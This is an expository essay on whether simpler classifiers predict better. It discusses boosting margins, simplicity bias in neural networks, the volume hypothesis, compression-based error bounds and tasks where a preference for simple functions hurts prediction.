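Domingos's argument is about learners that pick the best classifier they test and discard the rest. Boosting keeps every classifier it trains and combines their votes, so if one fits the data by chance, the others can outvote it. This may be why so many extra tests do so little harm, but it means we can't predict overfitting from the number of tests unless we also know what the learner does with the results.

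#### The margin explanation

In 1998 Schapire and colleagues proposed that extra rounds help because they make the votes more decisive. An object's margin is

(weight of the correct votes − weight of the incorrect votes) / total weight.

An object that gets 51% of the vote for its correct class has a margin of 0.02, and one that gets 90% has a margin of 0.80. Both count as correctly classified, so the training error doesn't show the difference. Extra rounds can raise the margins even after the training error reaches zero.

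An early upper limit on boosting's error on new objects was the training error plus a term that grows like the square root of *Td*/*m*, where *T* is the number of rounds, *d* is the VC dimension of the component classifiers and *m* is the number of training objects. Quadrupling the number of rounds doubles that term, which suggests that boosting should soon overfit. The limit that Schapire and colleagues proved does not depend on *T*. For any margin θ, it is

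the share of training objects with a margin of at most θ + a term that grows like √(*d*/(*m*θ²)).

If every margin is above 0.2, we can set θ to 0.2 and the first part is zero. If later rounds push every margin above 0.4, we can raise θ to 0.4, which halves the second part (apart from a slowly changing factor). The bound depends on the complexity of the component classifiers, *d*, but not on how many there are.

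#### Higher margins and worse predictions

Leo Breiman tested this explanation with arc-gv, a version of boosting designed to make the smallest margin as large as possible. It produced higher margins than AdaBoost but predicted worse in almost every case. Breiman had kept the size of the trees fixed, so complexity did not seem to explain the worse predictions.

Reyzin and Schapire repeated the experiment with 500 rounds and trees of exactly 16 leaves, and got the same result. But they also measured depth, the number of questions on a tree's longest path.

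| Data set | Error: AdaBoost | Error: arc-gv | Smallest margin: AdaBoost | Smallest margin: arc-gv | Depth: AdaBoost | Depth: arc-gv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46% | 3.04% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 7.86 | 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46% | 7.69% | 0.77 | 0.97 | 7.23 | 8.89 |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.96% | 1.76% | 0.88 | 0.95 | 7.41 | 7.47 |
| Handwritten 4s and 9s | 2.04% | 2.38% | 0.49 | 0.53 | 6.70 | 7.39 |
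| Splice (DNA) | 3.18% | 3.45% | 0.42 | 0.46 | 6.67 | 7.12 |

Arc-gv's trees were deeper on every data set. A tree with 16 leaves can take many more shapes if it is allowed to be deep, so arc-gv was in effect choosing from a larger set of trees. Its individual trees also had a bigger gap between training error and error on new objects. Reyzin and Schapire conclude that arc-gv predicted worse because its trees were more complex.

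The explanation is plausible, but depth can't be the only cause. On the handwritten 1s and 7s, the trees differed in depth by less than 1%, yet arc-gv made nearly twice as many errors. The large difference for ionosphere is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each test set had only 36 objects.

To keep complexity equal, Reyzin and Schapire then used trees with a single question. AdaBoost was more accurate than arc-gv on four of the five data sets. Arc-gv's smallest margin was still usually higher than AdaBoost's, but AdaBoost's average margin was much higher on all five. The theory depends on the whole distribution of margins, so this result doesn't contradict it.

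These experiments partly support a preference for simplicity, since they suggest that a vote predicts better when its components are simpler. But they don't support the Occam thesis for the finished classifier, which in the main experiment consisted of 500 trees with 31 nodes each. Domingos could also argue that arc-gv overfitted because it had more candidates to choose from, since deeper trees come from a larger set.

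The razor can also be defended by changing the measure of complexity. *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles* (2020) uses generalized degrees of freedom, which measure how strongly a method's fitted outputs react to small changes in the training data. In bagging, each tree learns from a random resample of the training set and the trees then vote. On a problem with two attributes, several bagged trees were less complex by this measure than one of the trees alone. This removes the paradox of a more complex ensemble predicting better than a single tree, but the measure describes how a learning method responds to data, while the Occam thesis is about the size of the classifier it produces.

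### Equal scores after unequal searches

Domingos accepts that, on the process-oriented view, a classifier's expected error depends on how the learner found it, and calls this only seemingly paradoxical. But the thesis compares classifiers with the *same* training performance, and for them the length of the search may not matter.

Suppose one classifier in 100 is good and classifies 90% of objects correctly, while the others classify half correctly. A learner tries some of them, with independent scores, and the best one gets 18 of the 20 training objects right. That classifier has a 94% chance of being good, whether the learner tried ten or ten thousand. A longer search increases the expected number of bad classifiers that score 18, but it increases the expected number of good ones that do so in the same proportion.

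If only one candidate in 10,000 is good, the chance falls to 14%. So once we know the score, the chance depends on the share of good classifiers among those the learner tried. Trying more classifiers tends to inflate the winner's training score, but if two searches end with equal scores, the longer search is a reason to trust its winner less only if it moved on to less promising candidates. That often happens, for example when a doctor first tries a few rules with a medical rationale and then lets a program test every combination of symptoms.

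Size can matter for the same reason. In Murphy and Pazzani's trials, both trees in each pair came from the same exhaustive search, yet the smaller one usually predicted better on their main problem, where a smaller share of the very large trees were correct. Domingos could reply that there are far more large trees to test, but that explanation still depends on size, because it relies on how many trees of each size exist. The claim that *only* the number of tests matters therefore seems too strong.

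A defender of the thesis can accept Domingos's argument and still use a classifier's size as a clue to how many others its maker tried. People often receive a classifier with no record of that number. If the maker tried short rules before long ones and stopped at the first that fit, a short rule indicates that the maker tried few.

A classifier's size is a reasonable clue to how many classifiers were tried, but this depends on the search method. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, testing every rule of up to three conditions takes 9,920 tests, whereas a beam search with a beam width of 5 can reach a longer rule, with five conditions, in at most 740. Pruning can also make the smaller tree take more tests to find, because the program grows a large tree first and then tries cutting it back.

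## Do neural networks with perfect training scores predict well because they are simple?

Large neural networks raise the same puzzle as boosting, which often improves a classifier that already makes no training errors. A neural network passes an object's attributes through layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the total. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the error on small batches of training objects.

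A large network has far more weights than there are training objects, so a vast number of weight settings fit the data perfectly. Most classifiers that fit a training set predict badly, but SGD usually finds one that predicts well. A popular explanation is that the one it finds is simple.

### Networks that fit random labels

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues gave random labels to the images in a standard training set. As Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, popular networks fit these labels almost perfectly, although the labels had no relation to the images. The same networks predicted well on new images when trained on the real labels.

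Because SGD could fit random labels, it must be able to reach a large set of classifiers. This ruled out the explanation that SGD reaches only a small part of what a network can express, which would have given a good guarantee on new data. Zhang and colleagues also switched off three common techniques for keeping networks simple, and the networks still predicted almost as well.

Noisy labels cause a further problem for capacity theory, which gives upper bounds on the difference between a classifier's training error and its error on new objects. Suppose 10% of all labels are wrong at random, so even the best classifier disagrees with 10% of new labels. A network that fits every training label has zero training error but an error of at least 10% on new labels. Any valid upper bound on the difference must therefore be at least 10 percentage points, however many training objects there are.

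In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a pattern called double descent. As they increased a learner's capacity, its error on new objects first fell and then rose, peaking when the learner could just barely fit all the training data. Textbooks advise stopping at the low point before this rise. But when Belkin and colleagues increased capacity further, the error fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Critics replied in 2023 that for several of these learners, the curve has the familiar U shape when capacity is measured better. They did not study deep networks.

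Double descent concerns the capacity of a set of classifiers, so it doesn't refute the Occam thesis, which concerns the simplicity of the classifier chosen from that set. Belkin's explanation of double descent even relies on simplicity. A larger set contains more classifiers that fit the data, so the simplest of them can be simpler than any that fit in the smaller set.

### The smoothest fit

Belkin proposed that a learner should pick the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly, and called this "a very pure form of Occam's razor". For some models, gradient descent does something similar without anyone having designed it to. Take a model that has two weights and predicts the number *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The only training object has *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1 and a true value of 2. These weights all fit:

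| Weights | Sum of their squares | Prediction for *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 and −3 | 34 | 5 |

If both weights start at zero, gradient descent changes them by the same amount, so both end at 1. Of all the weights that fit, these have the smallest sum of squares. They predict well if both attributes matter equally, but if only the first matters, the right weights are 2 and 0.

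Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in 2025 that deep learning is less mysterious than people think. In Sterkenburg and colleagues' account, Wilson's recipe combines a flexible set of classifiers, a requirement to fit the data, and a preference for the simpler of those that fit. "Simpler" here means lower Kolmogorov complexity. The puzzle also arises outside neural networks. In 2020 Wilson and Pavel Izmailov repeated Zhang's experiments with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that can fit almost anything but strongly favours simple functions.

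### What random weights compute

Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured this preference in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They used their 128 objects with seven yes-or-no attributes, which a classifier can label in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, ways. They drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which classifier each draw produced. The share of draws that produced a given classifier estimates its prior probability.

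To measure a classifier's complexity, they wrote the classes it gave the 128 objects in a fixed order, as a string of zeros and ones, and applied a method based on Lempel-Ziv compression. Such methods count the new patterns in a string from left to right, so a string of all zeros has low complexity and a string of coin flips has high complexity. The measure is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, and other measures gave similar results.

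The probability that a random network computed a particular classifier fell roughly as 2^−*K*, where *K* is the classifier's complexity. But the number of classifiers with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*. The two effects cancel, so a random network was about as likely to compute a classifier of one complexity as of another.

This balance is easily upset. If the probability fell as 2^(−0.9*K*), a random network would be 256 times as likely to compute a classifier of complexity 100 as one of complexity 20. Mingard and colleagues stress in their 2023 preprint that even a modest weakening of the preference for simplicity can greatly reduce accuracy.

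#### Weakening the preference

Earlier studies had found a bias toward simple classifiers but could not vary it much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their accuracy. Mingard and colleagues were able to vary the bias by using the tanh function in each unit. They drew the weights from a bell curve and increased its standard deviation from 1 to 8. This weakens the bias by moving such a network from an "ordered" regime to a "chaotic" one, in which small differences between objects grow from layer to layer. At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest classifiers were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average one, but there are so many complex classifiers that random networks usually computed one of those.

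They then trained both versions on 64 of the objects, stopping as soon as a network classified all 64 correctly, and tested them on the other 64. They did this from 1,000 random starting points for each version and each true relationship.

- When the true relationship was simple, the chaotic networks predicted significantly worse than the ordered ones.
- As the relationship became more complex, the difference narrowed, and both versions did badly on the most complex ones.
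- The ordered networks most often ended up with a classifier simpler than the true relationship, while the chaotic ones typically ended up with a more complex one.

In another experiment, with 100 training objects and 10,000 samples, every fitting classifier from the ordered network had a complexity below about 70, and every one from the chaotic network had a complexity above about 70.

These comparisons meet the strict reading, since every network classified its whole training set correctly. They support the Occam thesis for simple relationships, but simplicity helps only up to a point. When Mingard and colleagues looked for the classifiers with the fewest errors at each level of complexity, the best ones were about as complex as the true relationship. Similarly, Murphy and Pazzani found that the smallest tree that fit was often too small.

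A test that capped the complexity of classifiers supports the thesis more directly. When the cap was below the complexity of the true relationship, learners usually couldn't fit the data. They predicted best when the cap equaled that complexity. As the cap rose further, a learner that chose at random among the permitted classifiers that fit the data made steadily more errors. Most permitted classifiers have complexity close to the cap, so the more complex ones must have predicted worse on average. The ordered network's error hardly changed, because it rarely chose a complex classifier even when the cap allowed one.

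#### Predicting what training will find

Mingard and colleagues also predicted roughly how complex the trained networks' classifiers would be, by multiplying each classifier's prior probability by its chance of fitting all *m* training objects. That chance is about (1 − *e*)^*m* for a classifier with error rate *e*. With 64 training objects, a classifier with a 5% error rate has a 3.8% chance of fitting them all, so SGD should find it as often as the true classifier only if its prior probability is about 27 times as high. If prior probability falls as 2^−*K*, it would have to be about five bits simpler than the true classifier.

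The predictions matched the main trends for both versions of the network. This suggests that, on this problem, SGD works much like drawing random weights until a network fits.

The results were similar for images. Networks trained on 1,000 handwritten digits or 5,000 colour photographs predicted worse with a larger standard deviation or more layers, both of which make networks more chaotic. When Mingard and colleagues gave a quarter or half of the digits wrong labels, the ordered networks' advantage shrank. However, they could not repeat the full calculation because these networks were too large.

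### Drawing weights until a network fits

Another way to learn what SGD contributes is to find a fit without it, by drawing all the weights at random until the network fits the training set. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues used this "guess and check" method to support what they called the volume hypothesis, according to which the weight settings that fit and predict well take up much more of the space of possible weights than those that fit and predict badly. If so, almost any method of finding a fit will find one that predicts well.

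Volumes can differ enormously when there are many weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that if each of *N* weights can vary twice as far without spoiling the fit, the volume is 2^*N* times as large. It also cites experiments in which training networks on deliberately wrong labels produced settings that predicted very badly and had much smaller volumes.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the guess-and-check comparison. The task was to tell handwritten zeros from sevens, and they kept only networks that classified all 16 training images correctly, which meets the strict reading. The networks with random weights classified 82.8% of new images correctly on average. Networks trained with SGD scored 83.6% when they started from the weights Chiang and colleagues had used, which were so unusually large that training nearly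 stopped once a network fitted the data. With standard starting weights, SGD networks scored 96.3%, making less than a quarter as many errors as the random networks.

So a typical network that fits the training data predicts much better than chance but much worse than one trained properly. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from random networks that already fitted all 16 images, and this almost always improved their predictions. Each network before this extra training is strictly matched with the same network afterwards. The later network also tended to have larger margins relative to how steeply its output changes, which is a kind of smoothness. This fits Belkin's principle, although SGD may have improved other things too.

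The starting weights also make Mingard and colleagues' results on images harder to interpret. Peleg and Hein used units for which the overall scale of the weights doesn't affect the class a random network assigns. Changing the scale therefore didn't change the preference for simple classifiers, but it changed SGD's accuracy by almost 13 percentage points. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, a larger standard deviation for the starting weights might similarly have disrupted training as well as weakening the preference. Their calculation for the 128 objects is evidence against this, because it predicted the results from the preference alone, but they had no such calculation for the images.

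#### More data, smaller gap

Guess and check becomes impractical with more than a few dozen images, because a random network almost never fits them all. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used a method from physics to estimate the results guess and check would give with up to 600 images. Every weight in their networks was either 1 or −1. There were ten classes, so guessing a class at random would be right 10% of the time. The table compares typical random networks that fit every training image with networks trained by gradient descent.

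| Training images | Digits: random weights | Digits: trained | Clothing: random weights | Clothing: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of training usually shrank as the number of images grew. With a deeper network on the digits, however, it fell from 25.7 to 8.3 points and then rose to 12.6.

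Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found more support for the volume hypothesis in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. In the version published in 2026, the weight settings that took up the most volume generally predicted better than those SGD found, especially in narrow networks. But they compared networks with low training loss, which is closer to the within-limits reading than to the strict one. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the hypothesis fails for matrix factorization, a simplified kind of network, when the network is wide compared with its depth.

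None of these studies compared each network's description length with its accuracy. Pakman and colleagues think that volume matters only because random weights favour simple classifiers, and that these predict well when the task is simple too. Mingard and colleagues' results make that plausible, but the accuracy of random networks isn't separate evidence for it.

### When the larger network predicts better

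Pakman and colleagues' results do allow a direct test of the Occam thesis if we measure a network's simplicity by the number of bits needed to write out its weights. Each weight takes one bit. The network in the table takes 75,958 bits, and a wider one they also tested takes 151,862. We can compare the two networks for each combination of image set, number of training images and method of finding a fit (random weights, or either of two kinds of gradient descent). The larger network was more accurate in 17 of these 18 comparisons, and its accuracy was 2.5 percentage points higher on average across all 18.

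Several of these differences are small enough to be chance, and the comparisons share the same data. But nothing in them favours the network with the shorter description. Peleg and Hein found that widening a network improved the results of SGD and made little difference to random networks, while adding layers made random networks worse and never clearly helped SGD. (They used at most 32 training images, and accept that deeper networks can do better with more data.)

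A defender of the thesis can reply, as with padded rules and trees, that one should measure the shortest description of the function instead of the list of weights. But nobody can calculate the length of that description for a large network.

#### Fitting the noise

Simplicity is a difficult explanation for good predictions when the training labels are noisy, because a classifier that fits noisy labels can't have a short description. Nikolaou (2026) shows this with an artificial task in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*. Each object has one informative attribute, with values from 0 to 7, and 16 irrelevant yes-or-no attributes. The true class depends only on whether the informative value is at least 4, but 15% of the recorded labels are wrong. A classifier that fits all 4,096 training labels must store about 2,400 bits about these accidental errors, however well it predicts.

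Nikolaou compared five learners with the same training error of about 0.1%. Even the best possible classifier has a 15% error rate on new labels, so the table gives each learner's error above that 15%.

| Learner | Additional error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Memorize-and-smooth | 0.1 |
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 0.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 6.4 |
| Copying the most similar training object's label | 12.5 |
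| A single decision tree | 13.1 |

Nikolaou designed the memorize-and-smooth learner for this comparison. It stores every training object and its label in a table, and returns the stored label if the same object appears again. For any other object, it predicts the most common label among training objects with the same informative value. The resulting classifier is enormous when written out, but it predicts almost as well as possible. The random forest is also much larger than a single tree, and it made far fewer additional errors than the tree did.

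The complexity needed to fit wrong labels harms prediction only if it affects predictions for other objects. One wrong label can determine the class of a whole region in the single tree, but in the memorize-and-smooth classifier it affects only its own object. Peter Bartlett and colleagues described something similar in linear models and simplified networks in 2021. The function that fits the data is the sum of a simple part, which is useful for prediction, and a "spiky" part, which fits the noise without doing much harm elsewhere.

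Nikolaou's own measure, which ranked all five learners correctly, is how much a learner's prediction for a new object varies between training sets. This is a property of learners, so it can't be used to choose between two finished classifiers. Choosing the smallest network that fits doesn't solve the problem of noise either. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves, under certain assumptions, that both the smallest network and a random network that fit noisy labels show "tempered" overfitting, which means that their error settles above the lowest possible level.

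### Error limits for compressed networks

The theorems about short classifiers give a useless ceiling on the error rate of a large network whose weights are written out in full. Suppose a network has a million 32-bit weights and fits 50,000 training objects. The formula then puts the ceiling above 44,000%. If one can compress the network to 5,000 bits, using a code fixed in advance, and it still fits the training objects, the ceiling drops to about 7%.

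In 2019, Wenda Zhou and colleagues used a more flexible version of this theorem, called a PAC-Bayes bound, to get error limits below 100% for real networks. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues did the same in 2022 and presented their limits as a form of Occam's razor. The limit that Goldblum and colleagues later calculated for networks trained on tables is also based on compression.

Random weights allow a similar calculation without any compression. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) proves a limit based on the probability *p* that a random network fits the training set. If *p* is one in 10,000, it takes 10,000 draws on average to find a fit. Pakman and colleagues explain that this is like choosing from a list of 10,000 classifiers. With *m* training objects, the error rate should therefore be at most roughly

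ln(1/*p*) / *m*.

For 64 objects this gives a limit of 14%. If a random network were no more likely to fit than coin flips, *p* would be 2^−64 and the limit would be 69%, which is worse than the 50% error expected from guessing between two classes.

Both calculations can help to explain why a particular network predicts well. But like the earlier theorems, they give only upper limits.

### What the word "simple" takes for granted

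In August 2026 Sterkenburg and colleagues argued that all these explanations have the same gap. Belkin, Wilson, and Mingard and colleagues identify a preference that breaks the tie between networks that fit, describe it as a preference for simplicity, and then take such a preference to be good for prediction. Sterkenburg and colleagues question the last step. Capacity theory has a theorem that connects the simplicity of a set of classifiers with good predictions, so calling low capacity "simplicity" is harmless, but they know of no comparable theorem for individual networks. Calling a low norm or a low Kolmogorov complexity "simple" therefore makes a substantial assumption about the task look like an application of Occam's razor.

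They consider two possible exceptions. Some limits on error depend on the size of a trained network's weights, but these limits apply to a whole set of networks picked out by the weights, and they typically become useless when a network fits its data perfectly. The compression limits do apply to individual networks, but they are tight only when the networks that fit compress well. Lotfi and colleagues explain this by the "tremendous amount of structure" in real data, which is the kind of assumption Sterkenburg and colleagues want someone to defend.

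Wilson could answer that we need no assumption about the world once we have a compressed network. If the code was fixed in advance and a 5,000-bit network fits 50,000 objects, the theorem limits the network's error with high probability, whatever the true relationship is. Anyone can check that the network is short and fits the objects. This seems a good explanation of why that network predicts well.

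But it doesn't explain why such a short network exists, or why that network should predict better than a longer one that also fits. The guarantee still depends on the choice of code.

Mingard and colleagues have a different answer, because their prior comes from the network and is not their choice. They found that it favours strings that are also simple by an ordinary compression measure, so their claim that networks are biased towards simple classifiers is an empirical finding that could have been false. They also say that this bias helps only if the data have the right structure, and in their own experiments it fails on complex relationships. Sterkenburg and colleagues' complaint that the label hides an assumption is therefore less fair to them than to someone who offers Occam's razor as a general principle, but it still applies to the question of why real tasks should suit this prior.

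### Three places to look for the missing assumption

The boldest option is to say that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning about physics, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find such a general assumption hard to believe. They add that the success of neural networks can't be the main evidence for the assumption, since the assumption is supposed to explain that success.

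Goldblum and colleagues showed that real labels compress far better than random ones, which gives Wilson separate evidence. Mingard and colleagues instead suggest that the success of networks across many sciences tells us something about the structure of nature. That may be right, but it isn't an independent reason to expect networks to succeed.

The second option is that people make the data simple. Researchers decide what to measure, which cases to include and how to sort them into classes, and this may leave simple patterns for a network to find. Webb and Murphy made similar points about the attributes in tables. This explanation is harder to apply to photographs, because the network gets only the colour of each pixel and has to find the useful patterns itself. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that collecting and sorting the images could still create patterns that nobody designed, but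 they concede that text from the internet involves hardly any such work. Advocates could test this explanation by comparing networks on carefully curated data and on raw data from the same source.

The third option is to defend the preference one domain at a time. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that photographs of the real world have particular statistical regularities, including correlations among many pixels at once, and that deep networks are good at exploiting them. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this approach "something of a retreat", because it replaces a general principle with separate studies of which preferences suit which tasks. They also doubt that Batterman and Woodward would call this structure simplicity.

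Mingard and colleagues could accept this weaker claim without changing much. They can repeat their method of weakening the preference for simplicity in any domain, and if accuracy doesn't fall, simplicity wasn't what helped. The weaker claim would be a bigger problem for Wilson, who recommends combining flexibility with a preference for simplicity to build general-purpose learners.

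## On which tasks do neural networks predict worse for preferring simplicity?

If a preference for simple functions suits some tasks better than others, weakening it should improve a neural network's predictions on some of them. Researchers have found that the preference does harm in two situations. In the first, the true relationship is more complex than the functions networks favour. In the second, a simple clue predicts the class in the training data as well as a more complex one does. The network learns the simple clue, which fails on new objects from a different source.

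### Searching for a better bias

Each unit in a network applies an activation function to its total. The most common one, ReLU, returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Earlier work had found that ReLU does much to make networks favour simple functions, so Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for activation functions that would help networks predict better on particular data sets (*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*).

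They described an activation function by its values at about 50 points, with straight lines between them, so it could be smooth, jagged or wavy. The search repeated three steps:

1. Split the training data at random into two parts, and give a network new random weights.
2. Train the network on one part without changing the activation function.
3. Measure the network's error on the other part, and adjust the activation function slightly to reduce it.

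They then fixed the best function from the search and trained new networks with it in the usual way. They had searched only for accuracy, and measured complexity afterwards by moving in a straight line from one training object to another and adding up the rises and falls in the network's output.

On four standard image collections, the search barely improved classification. When it started from ReLU, it ended up close to GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU that was already popular. Teney and colleagues conclude that researchers had found a nearly optimal bias for such tasks by trial and error.

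They then kept the same images but changed the form of the answer. Instead of picking one of ten classes, the network had to output a single number, which they rounded to the nearest class number. Networks with four hidden layers had these accuracies:

| Images | ReLU | Function found for that collection |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 76.7% | 79.7% |
| Clothing | 73.9% | 75.1% |
| House numbers | 42.9% | 54.1% |
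| Colour photographs | 16.1% | 22.6% |

The classes are numbered arbitrarily, so two classes that look alike can have very different numbers, and the output has to change abruptly between them. On these tasks, more complex networks tended to be more accurate, unlike in ordinary classification.

Complexity is only part of the explanation, though. The activation function found for colour photographs reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 76.7% to 57.6%. On house numbers, networks with different activation functions differed in accuracy even when they were equally complex. The search had found biases that suited particular tasks, not just a bias towards greater complexity.

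### Tables and arithmetic

Neural networks often predict less accurately than boosted decision trees on tabular data. Teney and colleagues suspected that this was partly because networks prefer smooth functions. Similar images usually belong to the same class, but in a table, moving from one day of the week to the next can change the class.

In tests on 16 tables of real data, ReLU networks were generally less accurate than the decision trees, but new activation functions closed the gap. So did the simpler change of using the tanh function and multiplying its input by a number tuned on held-out data. A larger number makes the output change more sharply. The best networks applied a separate learned function to each attribute and drew sharp boundaries much like a decision tree's.

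The best level of complexity varied between tabular data sets. Teney and colleagues found that low complexity was best on a data set about credit card defaults, and that ReLU networks did quite well there. On another credit data set, accuracy peaked at a higher complexity and the gain over ReLU networks was larger. Murphy had similarly found in experiments with trees that the best size depends on the target.

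This need not conflict with Goldblum and colleagues' finding that the labels in most of their tables compress well, because labels can be far from random and still require a more jagged function than ReLU networks are biased towards.

The largest improvements were on arithmetic. One task was to add two whole numbers from 0 to 26 and subtract 27 if the total was 27 or more. The networks trained on 80% of the 729 possible pairs. A ReLU network fitted the training pairs long before it could predict the answers for the rest, a delay known as grokking. With a learned, wave-like activation function, the network reached high accuracy on new pairs about ten times faster.

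Across 22 such tasks, a single activation function optimized for all of them scored 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. (These are not plain accuracies. The score measures speed on the tasks that ReLU networks can solve and accuracy on the others, as a share of the best result for each task.)

Whether this counts as a failure of simplicity depends on how simplicity is measured. The addition rule is jagged, because the output drops from 26 to 0 when the total reaches 27, but it is very short when written as a program. ReLU networks do badly here because they favour functions that are too smooth, which counts against preferring simplicity if simplicity means smoothness. If it means short description length, the networks do badly because they are slow to find a very simple rule, and a defender of the Occam thesis could cite the result in its favour.

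### Does a better bias refute the thesis?

In all these tests the new objects came from the same source as the training data, so the results bear on the Occam thesis. But they don't refute it, because the networks being compared may not have fit the training data equally well. Teney and colleagues kept the version of each network that did best on held-out data during training. The more complex networks also had an advantage besides complexity, since their activation functions came from a search for accuracy on held-out data. Webb's grafted trees had a similar advantage, because the training data supported each added branch.

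The results show that strengthening a preference for smooth functions can reduce accuracy on real tasks. Teney and colleagues accept that the usual preference is very effective on average, which is closer to the Occam thesis.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the strict reading in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, a follow-up on transformers, the networks behind most language models. They replaced two of a transformer's standard functions with learned ones. One task was nested arithmetic in which only the remainder after division by 7 counts, so that (2 − (6 − 1)) × 3 equals 5. Standard transformers fitted the training examples perfectly but made mistakes on new ones, and the versions with learned functions fixed this. The result counts against the thesis only if those versions also compute more complex functions than the standard transformers do, which better predictions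 alone don't show.

The optimized designs were specialized. One optimized for memorizing pairs of numbers was 43 percentage points more accurate than the standard transformer at that task after a fixed amount of training, but 15 points less accurate at copying a sequence. On English text and computer code, the improvements were small but consistent, and they carried over better between data sets. Teney and colleagues think this challenges the view they attribute to Goldblum and colleagues, that one architecture can be optimal for a vast range of tasks.

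Results for image classification also vary more than the first four collections suggest. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP, a family of larger networks that match images with text. They strengthened or weakened the preference for simplicity by smoothing the activation functions in some networks and rescaling the layers in others. To check the effect, they measured the ratio of a network's sensitivity to coarse features to its sensitivity to fine detail. In one network this ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42 as they strengthened the preference, while a measure adapted from Teney's barely changed.

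After further training, the more complex networks better resisted adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to make a network misclassify it. Networks with a stronger preference for simplicity did better on attacks designed against another network and on test images from a different source, as in one test with wildlife photographs. The results suggest that a preference for simplicity can hurt predictions in one image classification test and help in another, although the adjustments may have changed more than simplicity.

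### Birds and backgrounds

A simple classifier can also fail badly when the source of the data changes. Suppose a training set has 50 photographs of water birds, all in front of water, and 50 of land birds, all in front of land. One classifier looks only at the background, and another looks at the shape of the bird. Both get all 100 right, so they are strictly matched, and the one that uses the background is simpler.

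Now suppose that 2% of the birds at this source are in front of the "wrong" background. A sample of 100 photographs has a 13% chance of including none of them. If the shape rule is always right, the two classifiers do as follows on new photographs:

| New photographs | Birds with the wrong background | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same source | 2% | 98% right | 100% right |
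| From a zoo | 50% | 50% right | 100% right |

The two-point loss on data from the same source is an ordinary exception to the Occam thesis. It is less clear whether the 50-point loss at the zoo is also an exception, because Webb refers to objects "outside the training set" without specifying where they come from.

If new objects can come from any source, there is no definite answer to whether the thesis is true. When two classifiers disagree about some objects, one can choose a source that contains only objects the simpler one gets right, or only objects it gets wrong. It is therefore more reasonable to apply the thesis only to new objects from the same source as the training data. Learning theory makes the same restriction, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out. On that reading, failures on objects from a different source, such as the zoo, don't count against the thesis, but they still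 matter to anyone who wants to use the classifier there.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Harshay Shah and four colleagues built data sets in which several features each predicted the class perfectly, but some required a more complicated rule than others. The networks relied only on the simplest feature, even when there were 249 complex ones. Scrambling all 249 left a network's predictions perfect, while scrambling the simple one reduced them to chance. The networks could learn the complex features, and a classifier that used all of them would have had a larger margin.

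Teney and colleagues tried to weaken this preference. They joined a handwritten digit and a colour photograph into one image, and in training either half was enough to identify the class. A ReLU network used only the digit. When they made the digit uninformative, the network was right about 10% of the time, which is chance for ten classes. A new activation function shifted the network towards the photograph, but with enough training it went back to relying mainly on the digit. To find that function, they needed held-out images in which only the photograph was informative, and someone who doesn't know which clue will fail can't prepare those.

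### The cost of a rule and the cost of its errors

Shah's networks could rely on the simple feature because it never failed in training. When a simple feature sometimes fails, the amount of training data matters. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) explain this with minimum description length, treating a network as if it chose the rule that gives the shortest total message encoding both the rule and the training labels. Each rule takes a fixed number of bits, but the labels take more bits as the number of training objects grows.

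Suppose the background rule takes 20 bits and the shape rule takes 200. The shape rule determines every label, so the labels take no further bits. The background rule is wrong 2% of the time, which leaves an average of 0.14 bits per label. The expected totals are:

| Training photographs | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34 bits | 200 bits |
| 1,000 | 161 bits | 200 bits |
| 2,000 | 303 bits | 200 bits |

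The shape rule gives the shorter total description once there are about 1,270 photographs. If the background were wrong 25% of the time, about 220 would be enough. If it were never wrong, as was the case for Shah's networks, no number of photographs would be enough.

Marty and colleagues tested the account by training networks to classify whether a coloured handwritten digit was at least 5. In one version, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, and its colour gave it 75% of the time. Networks relied on colour when they had few training images and on shape when they had more. The change was gradual, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

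The researchers estimated a rule's complexity by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative, then adding up the extra bits needed to encode the labels before the network had learned the rule. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples. When they varied how reliable and how complex the features were, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

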